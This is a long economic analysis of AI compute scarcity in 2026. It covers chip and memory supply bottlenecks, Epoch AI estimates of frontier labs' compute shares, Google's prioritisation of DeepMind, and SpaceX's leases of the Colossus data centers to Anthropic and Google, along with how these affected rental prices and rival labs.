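When price doesn't determine who gets capacity, booking early helps. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reports that Nvidia was among the first to see the shortage coming and reserved large volumes of wafers, CoWoS packaging, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), circuit boards and the special glass cloth used in chip packages. Google also had strong demand, but it was slower to secure critical parts, and the resulting shortages limited its growth. A chip designer facing such shortages can't quickly switch manufacturers, because most companies finalize a chip's design one to three years ahead, and Samsung and Intel are behind TSMC at 3 nanometers.

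When chips go to whoever booked first, rival frontier labs' share of the loss depends on their suppliers' places in the queue. The earlier invented example, in which these labs bore 20% of the loss because they were less sensitive to price, does not apply here.

Labs mostly don't book manufacturing capacity at TSMC themselves. They rely on capacity booked by Nvidia, Google or Amazon, so a lab that rents many TPUs, as Anthropic does, may have been among those that went without compute when Google ran short of parts.

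Price matters more outside TSMC's most advanced factories. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that packaging companies and manufacturers of older types of chip were raising prices, and that some chip designers had orders from customers but no supply.

### Phones and PCs

Memory makers have relied on price to allocate supply more than TSMC has, and the Star-Telegram reports that they made record profits from the shortage. Phone and PC makers, which buy ordinary memory from the same companies, usually can't pay as much as AI companies.

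Cheap devices are the most exposed to rising memory prices. In a hypothetical example, memory costs the maker $20 for a phone that sells for $150 and $50 for one that sells for $1,000. If memory prices double, the added cost is about 13% of the selling price for the cheap phone and 5% for the expensive one. The maker can charge more, install less memory or stop making the model.

An order for 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 accelerators requires 28.8 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as much memory as 2.4 million phones with 12 gigabytes each. The number of phones affected could be higher, because a gigabyte of HBM takes up more factory capacity than a gigabyte of ordinary memory.

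Memory makers need a year or more to move production to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which AI chips use, so a new chip order at first takes little memory from phone and PC buyers. Later, more of the memory comes at those buyers' expense, and rival labs lose less compute than they otherwise would.

### Who was using the world's AI compute?

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were in operation if a chip typically takes one quarter to go from sale to use, or about 12 million if it takes two. In May 2026, Epoch AI thought that the five best-resourced frontier developers probably had less than half of the total, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%.

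Epoch AI published more detailed estimates for the five labs in September. The table divides each one by the two possible totals.

| Lab | Estimate for December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% | 10% |
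| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% | 8% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6,127,000 | | 38% | 51% |

"Less than half" therefore depends on how quickly companies install chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 18% or 24%. If all five labs were at the top of their intervals, they would have 55% of the 16 million, but Epoch AI is unlikely to have underestimated all five by that much. The figures for DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because their parent companies don't publish how much compute each lab gets.

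These totals exclude the compute that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add as much as five percentage points. It is debatable whether that compute belongs to the labs. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud, but has received none since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026.

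Others thus had about half of the world's AI compute or somewhat more, but some of it is harder for a frontier lab to get. For example, outside estimates put about half of Meta's AI compute by mid-2025 in systems that recommend posts and advertisements, and half in frontier AI. Meta credits AI recommendations with much of a 5% annual rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30% rise for video on Instagram, and Epoch AI thinks the extra revenue could easily reach tens of billions of dollars a year. Anthropic would have to offer Meta a lot of money to get those chips. They are more likely to go to Meta's own frontier lab, to which Mark Zuckerberg promised "industry-leading levels of compute".

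Cloud customers with long contracts also have some protection until the contracts expire. The most exposed users are probably those who own no chips and have no long-term contract, such as small developers, university researchers and companies that rent GPUs by the hour to run freely downloadable models. They pay the higher rental price immediately, and a cloud company can turn them away without breaking a contract. Some of them compete with frontier labs, but few could have trained a frontier model on the chips they rent.

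### When the landlord owns a rival lab

Google supplies and invests in Anthropic, and also owns Google DeepMind. It had about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. For 2026, it expected just over half of its AI compute to go to its cloud business, which rents TPUs to customers such as Anthropic and runs Gemini models for businesses. The rest goes to DeepMind's research and other internal uses, such as search and advertising.

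Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in an October 2026 podcast interview that DeepMind's research and frontier model development get Google's compute first, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*. Google then plans for its other businesses, basing cloud capacity on forecasts, signs of customer demand and existing commitments. A new customer looking for capacity in 2027 would find it "incredibly difficult" to get. *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, a longer account of the interview by 龙, quotes Pichai as saying that having enough compute for frontier work is non-negotiable, and that the cloud business is always giving up some short-term revenue to provide it.

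If Google follows these rules, the TPUs that Anthropic rents would otherwise have gone mainly to Google's other cloud customers, and DeepMind's research would lose little. But those customers include businesses that use Gemini. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Google had limited several clients' use of Gemini because it couldn't supply enough compute. Meta, among the most affected, had used Gemini to remove harmful content and scams. It told its staff to use AI more economically and moved some of the work to its own model, Muse Spark.

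The report doesn't connect these limits to Anthropic. Still, Google was short of compute for its own paying Gemini customers while it rented TPUs to a competitor. In these conditions, a chip that goes to Anthropic may reduce Google's Gemini sales without slowing DeepMind's next model. A third lab can also end up with less compute. When Meta moves work from Google's chips to its own, it has fewer left for other work.

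Pichai had a reason to emphasize DeepMind's priority, because the interview followed speculation that Google had given up competing at the frontier. He gave no figures, and having priority doesn't mean that researchers get all the compute they want. According to 龙, Pichai said that some constraint is good even for AI researchers because it pushes them to find more efficient methods. This suggests that DeepMind doesn't have all the compute it could use.

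Pichai said the compute available in 2026 reflected choices he had made in 2024. A rule that puts DeepMind first in 2026 therefore divides compute that Google had already ordered. Google has to decide how many TPUs to promise Anthropic for 2028 long before then, while it is also estimating how much DeepMind will need. If it underestimates DeepMind's needs, it may not be able to get the promised TPUs back.

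Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, rejects the idea that Anthropic's gain is Google's loss. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*, he said that revenue from renting out TPUs pays for research, and that larger orders get Google better terms from its suppliers. He also said that Google's own demand peaks during the day, so outside customers can use chips that would otherwise be idle at night.

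Running work at night on chips that nobody else wanted takes no compute from rivals, but a lab that rents whole data centers for years uses them at busy hours too. More revenue and better prices don't produce more TPUs when the parts have sold out. Larger orders might help DeepMind if they get Google a bigger allocation of wafers and memory than it could have got alone. Anthropic's demand would then increase Google's total compute, and the customers of Nvidia or AMD would bear much of the loss.

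Google has also placed TPUs outside its own buildings. Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, reports that by July Google had agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centers it doesn't own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September. Google uses the guarantees to sell TPUs. A TPU in one of these buildings doesn't take space or power that DeepMind could have used, but it is made from the same limited supply of parts.

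The amounts are large enough to affect Google's plans. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter, a draft of Anthropic's filing to go public lists spending that could reach $750 billion over the coming years. That includes $111 billion for Google's cloud and at least $160 billion for TPUs from Broadcom, which helps Google make them. More than a third of the total would go to Google's cloud or chips.

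Amazon's cloud was to receive another $110 billion. At the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in Indiana had Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, roughly 40% of Epoch AI's central estimate of Anthropic's compute. Epoch AI considers Amazon's own large models less mature than Google's, so Amazon's researchers were less likely than DeepMind's to have trained a rival frontier model with those chips. But Amazon signed a cloud contract with OpenAI in February 2026. Since then, capacity that Amazon gives to Anthropic might otherwise have gone to OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival.

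Amazon seems to have little spare compute. 龙 reports that, on a podcast, the investor Ben Horowitz quoted Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that cloud compute had sold out until 2028. The remark is second-hand, and "sold out" could mean several things, but it fits what Pichai said about 2027. A cloud company that has promised all its capacity can give one lab more only by giving another customer less than it promised, renting from someone else or building faster than it planned.

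### How long can the two leading labs take from everyone else?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world's. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, found that OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, so Anthropic may have spent more in the third quarter than in the previous two combined. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion in 2026, three times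 its 2025 total.

Labs can keep growing faster than the total only while other users have a large share left. Epoch AI calls this share headroom, and worked out roughly how long it would last. If the labs and the world each grow at a steady rate, then:

Share after t years = starting share × (labs' yearly growth / world's yearly growth)^t

Suppose the two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then rises by a third each year, doubling to 40% in about two and a half years and passing 80% within five. The table shows the example year by year, with the world's starting total set at 100.

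| Year | World total | Two leading labs | Their share | Everyone else | Labs' share of that year's new compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 80 | |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% | 220 | 30% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% | 580 | 40% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% | 1,420 | 53% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% | 2,980 | 71% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% | 3,820 | 95% |

Everyone else's compute grows every year, even though their share falls from 80% to 16%. It grows 2.75-fold in the first year, slightly less than the world's total, but only 28% in the fifth. A small developer might therefore not notice the labs' growth for some time, and then find it very hard to expand.

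The last column shows that by the fifth year the labs need 95% of the compute that suppliers add. In a sixth year they would need more than suppliers add, so they would have to take over compute that others were already using. Long before that, two labs that each wanted most of the new supply would be competing mainly with each other.

As a simple illustration, suppose that when one lab gains a chip, other users lose chips in proportion to what they have. If OpenAI and Anthropic each have 10% of the world's compute, everyone except Anthropic has 90%, so OpenAI's loss is 10/90, or 11%, of Anthropic's gain. If each has 40%, OpenAI's loss is 40/60, or 67%, which is six times as large a share. Actual losses won't be proportional, for the reasons given above, but OpenAI would still bear a larger share in the second case.

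Epoch AI called the calculation naive, and newer figures change the result. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, rather than tripling. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a return to tripling looks unlikely soon. The table below shows how long the two labs would take to reach each share, starting from 20%.

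| Labs' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years to 40% | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 4.8 | 9.7 |

The labs' own growth rate is harder to predict. OpenAI's threefold growth in spending could buy nearly four times as much compute each year, because AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective annually. But for a lab signing new contracts, the roughly 30% rise in GPU rental prices in early 2026 would cancel most of the gain from more cost-effective chips. Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that each lab would reach five to six gigawatts by the end of 2026, which implies about fourfold growth in compute.

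The first two rows of the table probably can't hold to the end. Spending on AI chips and data centers was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once the labs use most of the world's compute, quadrupling their compute every year would require total spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI sharply accelerated economic growth. Otherwise, growth in the leading labs' compute will slow to about the industry's rate.

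The calculation also takes the world's growth as given, although some of that growth may be a response to the two labs' orders.

### Buying chips to keep them from rivals

So far, every buyer has wanted chips in order to use them. A lab might also buy more than it can use, so that its rivals pay higher prices or go without. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. It makes sense only if the buyer gains more from harming its rivals than it spends on the surplus chips.

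In an open market, buying chips and leaving them idle is an expensive way to hurt another lab. Suppose, with invented figures, that other buyers want a million accelerators at $30,000 each, and a lab that needs 100,000 buys another 50,000 to leave idle. With the short-run elasticities used earlier, 0.1 for supply and 0.9 for demand, the price rises by about 5%. The lab spends nearly $1.6 billion on the idle chips and, because of the higher price, an extra $150 million on the chips it needs. Other buyers get 45,000 fewer accelerators. If rival frontier labs bear 20% of that loss, they get 9,000 fewer.

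The lab has therefore spent about $190,000 for each accelerator it kept from a rival, more than six times the price. If its rivals were buying 400,000 of the million accelerators, they also pay nearly $600 million extra for the ones they still get. But most of the harm falls on companies the lab had no reason to hurt.

Booking capacity in advance makes it cheaper for a lab to lock out rivals. If TSMC or a cloud company holds its prices steady, a large reservation doesn't raise the cost of the lab's other chips. The lab can also target one competitor, for example by reserving the site or the packaging capacity that competitor was about to sign for. An exclusive contract may work even better, because the supplier then turns the rival away and the lab doesn't have to pay for all of the supplier's output.

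According to TrendForce, Nvidia's early reservations left Google short of parts for TPUs. But Nvidia uses those parts to make accelerators, which it sells to customers including Google's cloud, so the reservations moved compute from people who rent TPUs to people who rent Nvidia's chips. They may well have helped Nvidia compete with Google as a chip designer, but they didn't keep the parts out of use. Nvidia also had more orders than it could fill, which is an ordinary reason to book early.

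OpenAI is the most obvious lab to suspect of leaving its rivals with less compute. It had the most compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimates, and has told investors that its lead is an advantage over Anthropic. Tae Kim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic is likely to suffer for underestimating how fast demand would grow.

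Buying early and boasting about it doesn't show that a lab is deliberately locking out rivals, because a lab that expects demand to triple will sign large contracts whatever it thinks of its competitors. The short-run effect on Anthropic is much the same either way, since it can't rent chips that OpenAI has already reserved. Signs of a deliberate lock-out would include large numbers of chips left idle for long periods, or contracts that forbid a supplier to serve other labs. With demand as strong as it was in 2026, OpenAI could probably use whatever it bought.

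The same strong demand makes it costly to hold chips back. Idle accelerators lose value as newer ones arrive, and during a shortage somebody will pay well to use them. If $1.5 billion worth of chips lasts five years, an owner who leaves them idle loses about $300 million a year in depreciation, plus the rent they could have earned. Renting them out makes their compute available to others again. Even if the owner refuses to deal with the lab it wants to hurt, another customer can take the chips and free capacity elsewhere. Something similar but less hostile happened when xAI leased a whole data center to Anthropic.

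New supply also weakens a lock-out, though slowly. Higher prices and longer queues give suppliers a reason to expand, and TrendForce expected the severe shortage of advanced packaging to ease slightly by 2027. Rivals can respond sooner by making large reservations of their own, so a buyer trying to corner the supply would have to outspend them. Anthropic had about $800 billion in contracts for TPUs and GPUs by October 2026, according to Downing, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier criticized competitors for taking too much risk with their spending.

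Financing also limits the strategy. A lab that signs for more compute than it can use still owes the rent if its revenue disappoints. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had already reduced investors' demand for its shares. A lab could still lock a rival out for a few months, which might matter if the rival needed the chips for its next model. To keep the rival out for years, the lab would have to pay for each new round of supply as it arrived.

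## What happened when labs leased or gave up chips?

Leasing an existing data center to a new tenant doesn't add to the supply of chips. The tenant gets accelerators that someone else was using, would have used or had left idle, so a lease shows who gives up compute without having to estimate how much suppliers expand. Companies arranged several such transfers in 2026. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had bought xAI in February, was the landlord in the largest ones.

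### What Anthropic rented

In May, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, xAI's data center in Memphis, and part of the newer Colossus 2. Anthropic would pay a lower fee in May and June, while the capacity came online, and then $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice (SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison, 2026).

Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 should add nearly as much compute as Colossus 1 has. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts Anthropic's total at roughly 325,000 GPUs. Colossus 1 has about 220,000, so the other 105,000 or so should be in Colossus 2, where Anthropic was adding GB200s in June, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. At 2.53 H100-equivalents each, those GPUs would supply about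 265,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 300,000 in Colossus 1.

Anthropic mainly needed the chips to serve customers. Axios reported Dario Amodei as saying that revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter, when the company had planned for tenfold. With the new capacity, Anthropic raised usage limits for its programming tool, Claude Code, and stopped slowing down paying subscribers at busy times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Without the lease, some customers would probably have switched to OpenAI or Google.

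### How fully had xAI used Colossus 1?

Musk's company had planned to train its best models on three campuses at once. *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that this went badly. The other two campuses were more than ten miles from Colossus 1, the links between the campuses caused delays, and some of the network equipment was aging.

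Colossus 1 also mixed different kinds of chips. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, that it had about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. In a training run, every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next, so the fast GB200s spend much of their time waiting for the H100s. The mix matters much less for serving users, because separate groups of chips can answer separate requests.

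SpaceX's prospectus described the lease as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, argues instead that SpaceX had no surplus and couldn't make the site work for Grok. Both accounts imply a similar loss for xAI, because chips it couldn't join to its main cluster were worth less to it than their number suggests.

The widely repeated figure of 11% for xAI's utilization compares the useful arithmetic its chips did with the most they could do in theory, according to The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*. On this measure, called model FLOPs utilization, a chip can run all day and still score 11% because it spends much of the time waiting for data. Tom's Hardware took the figure to mean that 89% of the cluster's computing power was going to waste, which makes the site look emptier than it was.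 The figure also covered about 500,000 GPUs, far more than Colossus 1 has. A researcher at a rival lab said that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to pass 40%.

Even so, 11% is low enough to suggest that Anthropic gained more from the lease than xAI lost. If Colossus 1 ran at 11%, its 300,000 H100-equivalents did as much useful arithmetic as 33,000 fully used H100s. At 40%, they would match 120,000. The comparison is rough because the 40% figure describes rival labs' own work, while Anthropic mostly used the site to serve users, which loads the chips differently.

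SpaceX also had a financial reason to rent out a site that xAI could have used. Tom's Hardware puts xAI's losses at about $6 billion a year, and SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public. Grok's developers could still have run many experiments on the 150,000 identical H100s there. The lease shows that SpaceX preferred the rent to xAI's use of the chips, but it doesn't show that the chips would otherwise have sat idle.

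According to the prospectus, Grok 5 was training on Colossus 2 in May, which supports Musk's claim that xAI had already moved its training there. SpaceX also told investors that it had enough compute for both its own models and its tenants, WIRED reported in *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. That claim is vague and comes from a document meant to sell shares, but SpaceX's later decisions are consistent with it. In May, Musk called the deal a 180-day lease and wrote, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." He also said that SpaceX might need the compute back if the market became very tight. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that the original terms let either side give notice from about August. By October, the companies had amended the terms so that neither could give notice before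 January 2027. SpaceX probably would not have agreed to that delay if it badly wanted its chips back.

### Google's lease and the newer chips

By June, Google was also renting GPUs from SpaceX. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that Google is reportedly paying $900 million a month for 110,000 GB200 and GB300 GPUs. That is about $11 per GPU-hour, roughly twice the spot price, the rate for renting by the hour without a long contract.

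Dwarkesh argues that frontier labs can't rely on the spot market because they need security for their models and their customers' data, and enough chips in one place to use them efficiently. If he is right, large secure blocks of chips can be much scarcer than published rental prices suggest, and rivals would find it hard to replace a block that a new lab rents. But Google may also have paid extra for fast delivery or for SpaceX's short commitment, so the premium may not be due entirely to scarcity.

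Google paid this much to rent Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX while it was leasing its own TPUs to Anthropic. In effect, it may have replaced some of the compute it had promised to one competitor by renting from another. If so, the loss from Anthropic's TPU contracts fell on xAI, or whoever else would have rented those GPUs, even though the TPUs were Google's.

Leasing out these newer chips was probably a bigger loss to xAI than leasing out Colossus 1. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a later version of the prospectus, describes Colossus 2 as part of a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", so xAI could have used any chips it leased out there to train Grok. Epoch AI reported in May that xAI aimed to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents, from a total of about 550,000 at both sites at the end of 2025. Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 was about 265,000. Google's 110,000 GPUs are equivalent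 to about 280,000 H100s, and presumably also come from Colossus 2 because Anthropic had the whole of Colossus 1. Subtracting both from the 1.4 million would leave xAI with roughly 860,000, more than it had before any of the leases.

But Anthropic's deal had grown by October. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic's prospectus put the payments at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything. If the additional $1.85 billion pays for Blackwell chips at $11 an hour, Anthropic is renting about 230,000 more chips, or roughly 580,000 H100-equivalents. xAI would then have fewer than 300,000 of the 1.4 million H100-equivalents left. This is a possibility rather than an estimate, because SpaceX may have built more than it planned in May or charged more for the same chips. Still, "xAI leased out chips it wasn't using" describes the May deal for Colossus 1 much better than it describes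 everything that followed.

### Who would have rented the chips instead?

A lease can greatly reduce the compute available to other tenants even if the owner gives up little. In May, Musk said SpaceX was discussing similar deals with other companies. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported in June that one of them was Reflection AI, a start-up that develops freely downloadable models, and that the extra compute might help it compete more directly with OpenAI and Anthropic. If Anthropic had turned down Colossus 1, SpaceX would probably have offered it to companies like Reflection AI.

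Suppose, with invented percentages, that without Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, xAI would have used 30% (90,000) of the 300,000 H100-equivalents that Anthropic gained, other tenants would have rented 50% (150,000), and 20% (60,000) would have stood idle. The displacement fraction is then 80%, even though no factory made extra chips, and only 30% of Anthropic's gain is a loss to xAI.

A lease can add to the compute in use without new production only if the chips would otherwise sit idle. But chips rarely stay idle for long during a shortage. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for an H100 and its share of the server costs about 15 cents an hour, so an owner makes money by renting the chip out at almost any realistic price. The idle 20% in the example would probably have shrunk within months as SpaceX found tenants or solved its network problems.

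### Why did rents rise?

Chip rental prices had risen about 30% by May, as expected if Anthropic and OpenAI were taking chips from others. Epoch AI thought the two labs had probably caused the increase. Dwarkesh says spot prices rose more than 40% from their February low.

Epoch AI based this on how fast the two labs were growing and how many contracts they had just signed. That is a sensible reason to suspect them, but Epoch AI did not estimate what rents would have been without them. It also mentioned Meta's heavy spending and a possible surge in demand for open models such as DeepSeek. Rents depend on total demand, so they would rise by the same amount whether Anthropic wanted 300,000 more chips and everyone else wanted 700,000 more, or the reverse.

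Anthropic's demand could rise even while rents fell. Before May, xAI kept Colossus 1 for itself. When Anthropic rented it, a large part of Anthropic's demand moved to chips that other renters had never been able to use, which may have left more capacity for them elsewhere. The H100 rental series that Citadel Securities cited peaked in May and fell steeply to a low in June, just as Colossus 1 was becoming available to Anthropic. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but many other things happened in those weeks.

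Chip rents rose again in the autumn. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter, the rent for Nvidia's B200 rose 48% from late August, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Cheaper tokens led people to use more of them, which takes more chips unless the models also become more efficient. So lower token prices don't mean that compute has become easier to get.

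Phillips also reports that total spending on AI had slowed sharply, especially at the companies that used it most. If that continues, labs will have less revenue to spend on compute, and rents could fall without any increase in supply.

### November's price cuts and the returned H200s

On November 24, the research firm SemiAnalysis told clients it saw signs of a broader cooldown in Nvidia chip prices. SpaceX had cut rent on small Blackwell clusters by 20% to 35%, and Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, as 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) reported.

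The cut looks less dramatic next to the wider market. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) reports that two price indexes for the B200 were still well above their levels three months earlier.

| Rent per GPU-hour | Earlier in the autumn | Late November or early December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Blackwell clusters, SpaceX's asking price | $15–15.50 | $10–12 | −20% to −35% |
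| B200, index by the data company Ornn | $6.38 | $8.92 | +40% |
| B200, index by SemiAnalysis | $5.52 | $6.62 | +20% |

The two indexes differ by more than $2, so they probably track different kinds of contract. Both are below SpaceX's asking price even after the cut. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* notes that the new price is close to what Anthropic and Google already paid SpaceX. Small tenants had been paying far more than large ones until the cut. SpaceX may simply have been charging too much.

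Parekh reports that Ornn's index had also fallen from its autumn peak, by 24% for the B300 since mid-October, and by 16% for the H200 and about 9% for the B200 since early November.

Anthropic's H200s are the clearest case of one lab's chips becoming available to others. SpaceX was offering them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price of $6.53. At that price, someone who couldn't afford an H200 before can rent one, or a company renting elsewhere can move and leave its old chips for others. Either way, if SpaceX fills the cluster, users other than Anthropic will have 50,000 more H200s than if Anthropic had renewed. The transfer was not due until December, and SpaceX might have to accept less than its $5 asking price.

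The offer also suggests that xAI still had little use for chips at Colossus 1 half a year after first giving them up. The H200s on offer are probably from that site, since Mirae's estimate of the chips there includes 50,000 H200s. SpaceX could have returned them to Grok's developers, but it offered a discount to find another tenant.

Anthropic's decision doesn't mean that it needed less compute. A GB200 at $11 an hour costs about $4.35 per H100-equivalent, while an H200 costs $5 even at SpaceX's reduced price. A lab that can get Blackwells like the GB200 therefore has good reason to give up H200s for work that depends on arithmetic speed. If most of the increase in Anthropic's payments to SpaceX is for Blackwells, it was adding over ten times as much compute as it was handing back. A rival that rents the returned H200s would gain far less compute from them than it loses to Anthropic's newer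 contracts.

Renters seem to pay for memory more than for speed. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200, but its rent in Ornn's index was only about 37% above the H200's market rent. The B200 has a third more memory, with eight stacks of HBM to the H200's six, so both chips rent for about $1.10 an hour per stack. This might be a coincidence, but it would be expected if most renters were serving models to users, where memory often matters most. Anthropic's H200s are therefore worth more to their next renter when measured by memory than when measured in H100-equivalents, which are based on speed.

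### What else pushed rents down?

Anthropic's 50,000 H200s were a small part of what came onto the market that month. In November, the US government stopped Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centers in Southeast Asia. Сизов reports that Finn Puklowski, who runs the neocloud General Compute, told TechCrunch that the ban might return about one gigawatt of compute to the market. Depending on the chips, that is roughly 700,000 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents, at least fourteen times the compute of the returned H200s. Ornn saw a single small dip in rents when the ban took effect. The ban could therefore explain the November decline as a whole better than Anthropic's returned chips could.

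The expected growth in chip supply in 2027 may also have mattered. Parekh cites a JPMorgan forecast from June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. SpaceX rents out its chips mostly on short terms, so it has more reason than most lessors to find customers before the newer chips arrive.

A forecast of more chips can reduce current rents on old chips while new ones remain hard to get. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" in the weeks before December. But the memory in an unsold server was made months earlier, and a chip designer can't take HBM out of an H200 to use in a new accelerator. Servers may therefore sit unsold even when memory makers have already promised most of their output for the following year.

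If the surplus of chips for rent lasts, cloud companies will eventually order fewer chips and the memory shortage will ease. A few weeks of lower rental prices are not enough to show that this has begun.

### Developers who rented too much

Some AI companies had more compute than they needed. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported on December 3 that brokers were hearing from start-ups that wanted to sublet servers. *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) reported that one was a well-known company that made tens of millions of dollars a month from its main AI business.

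If a start-up signs for 10,000 GPUs and uses 6,000, the other 4,000 sit idle until it sublets them. Until then, its contract keeps all 10,000 from other users. Counting a lab's contracts as its compute therefore overstates how much compute it can use, but not how much it has taken from others.

Subletting can also be routine. One broker expected AI companies to rent out GPUs whenever they weren't training a new model. A start-up that does this has secured enough chips for its busiest month and is recovering some of the cost in the others, so its spare chips are little evidence of weakening demand for AI.

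McKay suggests that the problem may be poor allocation rather than weak demand, since the rental indexes had stayed fairly steady. If so, some companies have too many chips while others are still looking for them, and subletting moves compute to the companies that need it without reducing rents much. But the indexes mostly cover neoclouds, and the largest cloud companies rent out far more compute. A glut at Microsoft or Amazon might take some time to show up in the indexes.

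## Does a new lab's demand lead to more capacity?

A lease moves chips from one company to another, but most of the capacity Anthropic has promised to pay for had not been built when it signed. Suppliers may be building more because of those promises, or they may have planned to build just as much for other customers. The answer depends partly on how long each kind of supply takes to expand.

### From renting chips to building factories

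Epoch AI estimated how long a lab has to wait for more compute as its total investment grows. A lab that outgrows the rental market has to buy chips, then build data centers, and eventually pay for factories.

| How the lab gets more compute | Lab's compute investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Renting existing GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
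| Building a data center | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Cloud companies keep some accelerators ready for new customers. Google Cloud, for example, lets customers reserve up to 1,024 TPUs a few hours or days ahead. Buying chips takes longer, as when Meta waited six months for 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, an older chip. In six months a manufacturer can move a customer up the queue, but it can't equip a new production line.

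Upgrading a factory takes about two years. The machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, arrive 12 to 18 months after the order, and the manufacturer then needs time to install them and reduce defects. A new factory takes about three years to build, and permits and preparation can add more time.

The spending levels in the table are out of date. In 2026 Anthropic spent billions of dollars renting existing chips, including a whole data center from a rival, so the rental market is much larger than $30 million. The wait for a new factory can also be shorter than four years. In October, TSMC said it would build another 3-nanometer factory in Tainan and start volume production there in the first half of 2028, at most 20 months after the announcement, according to a transcript published by Wallstreetcn. But TSMC already runs the process in Tainan, and it may have made the decision well before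 announcing it.

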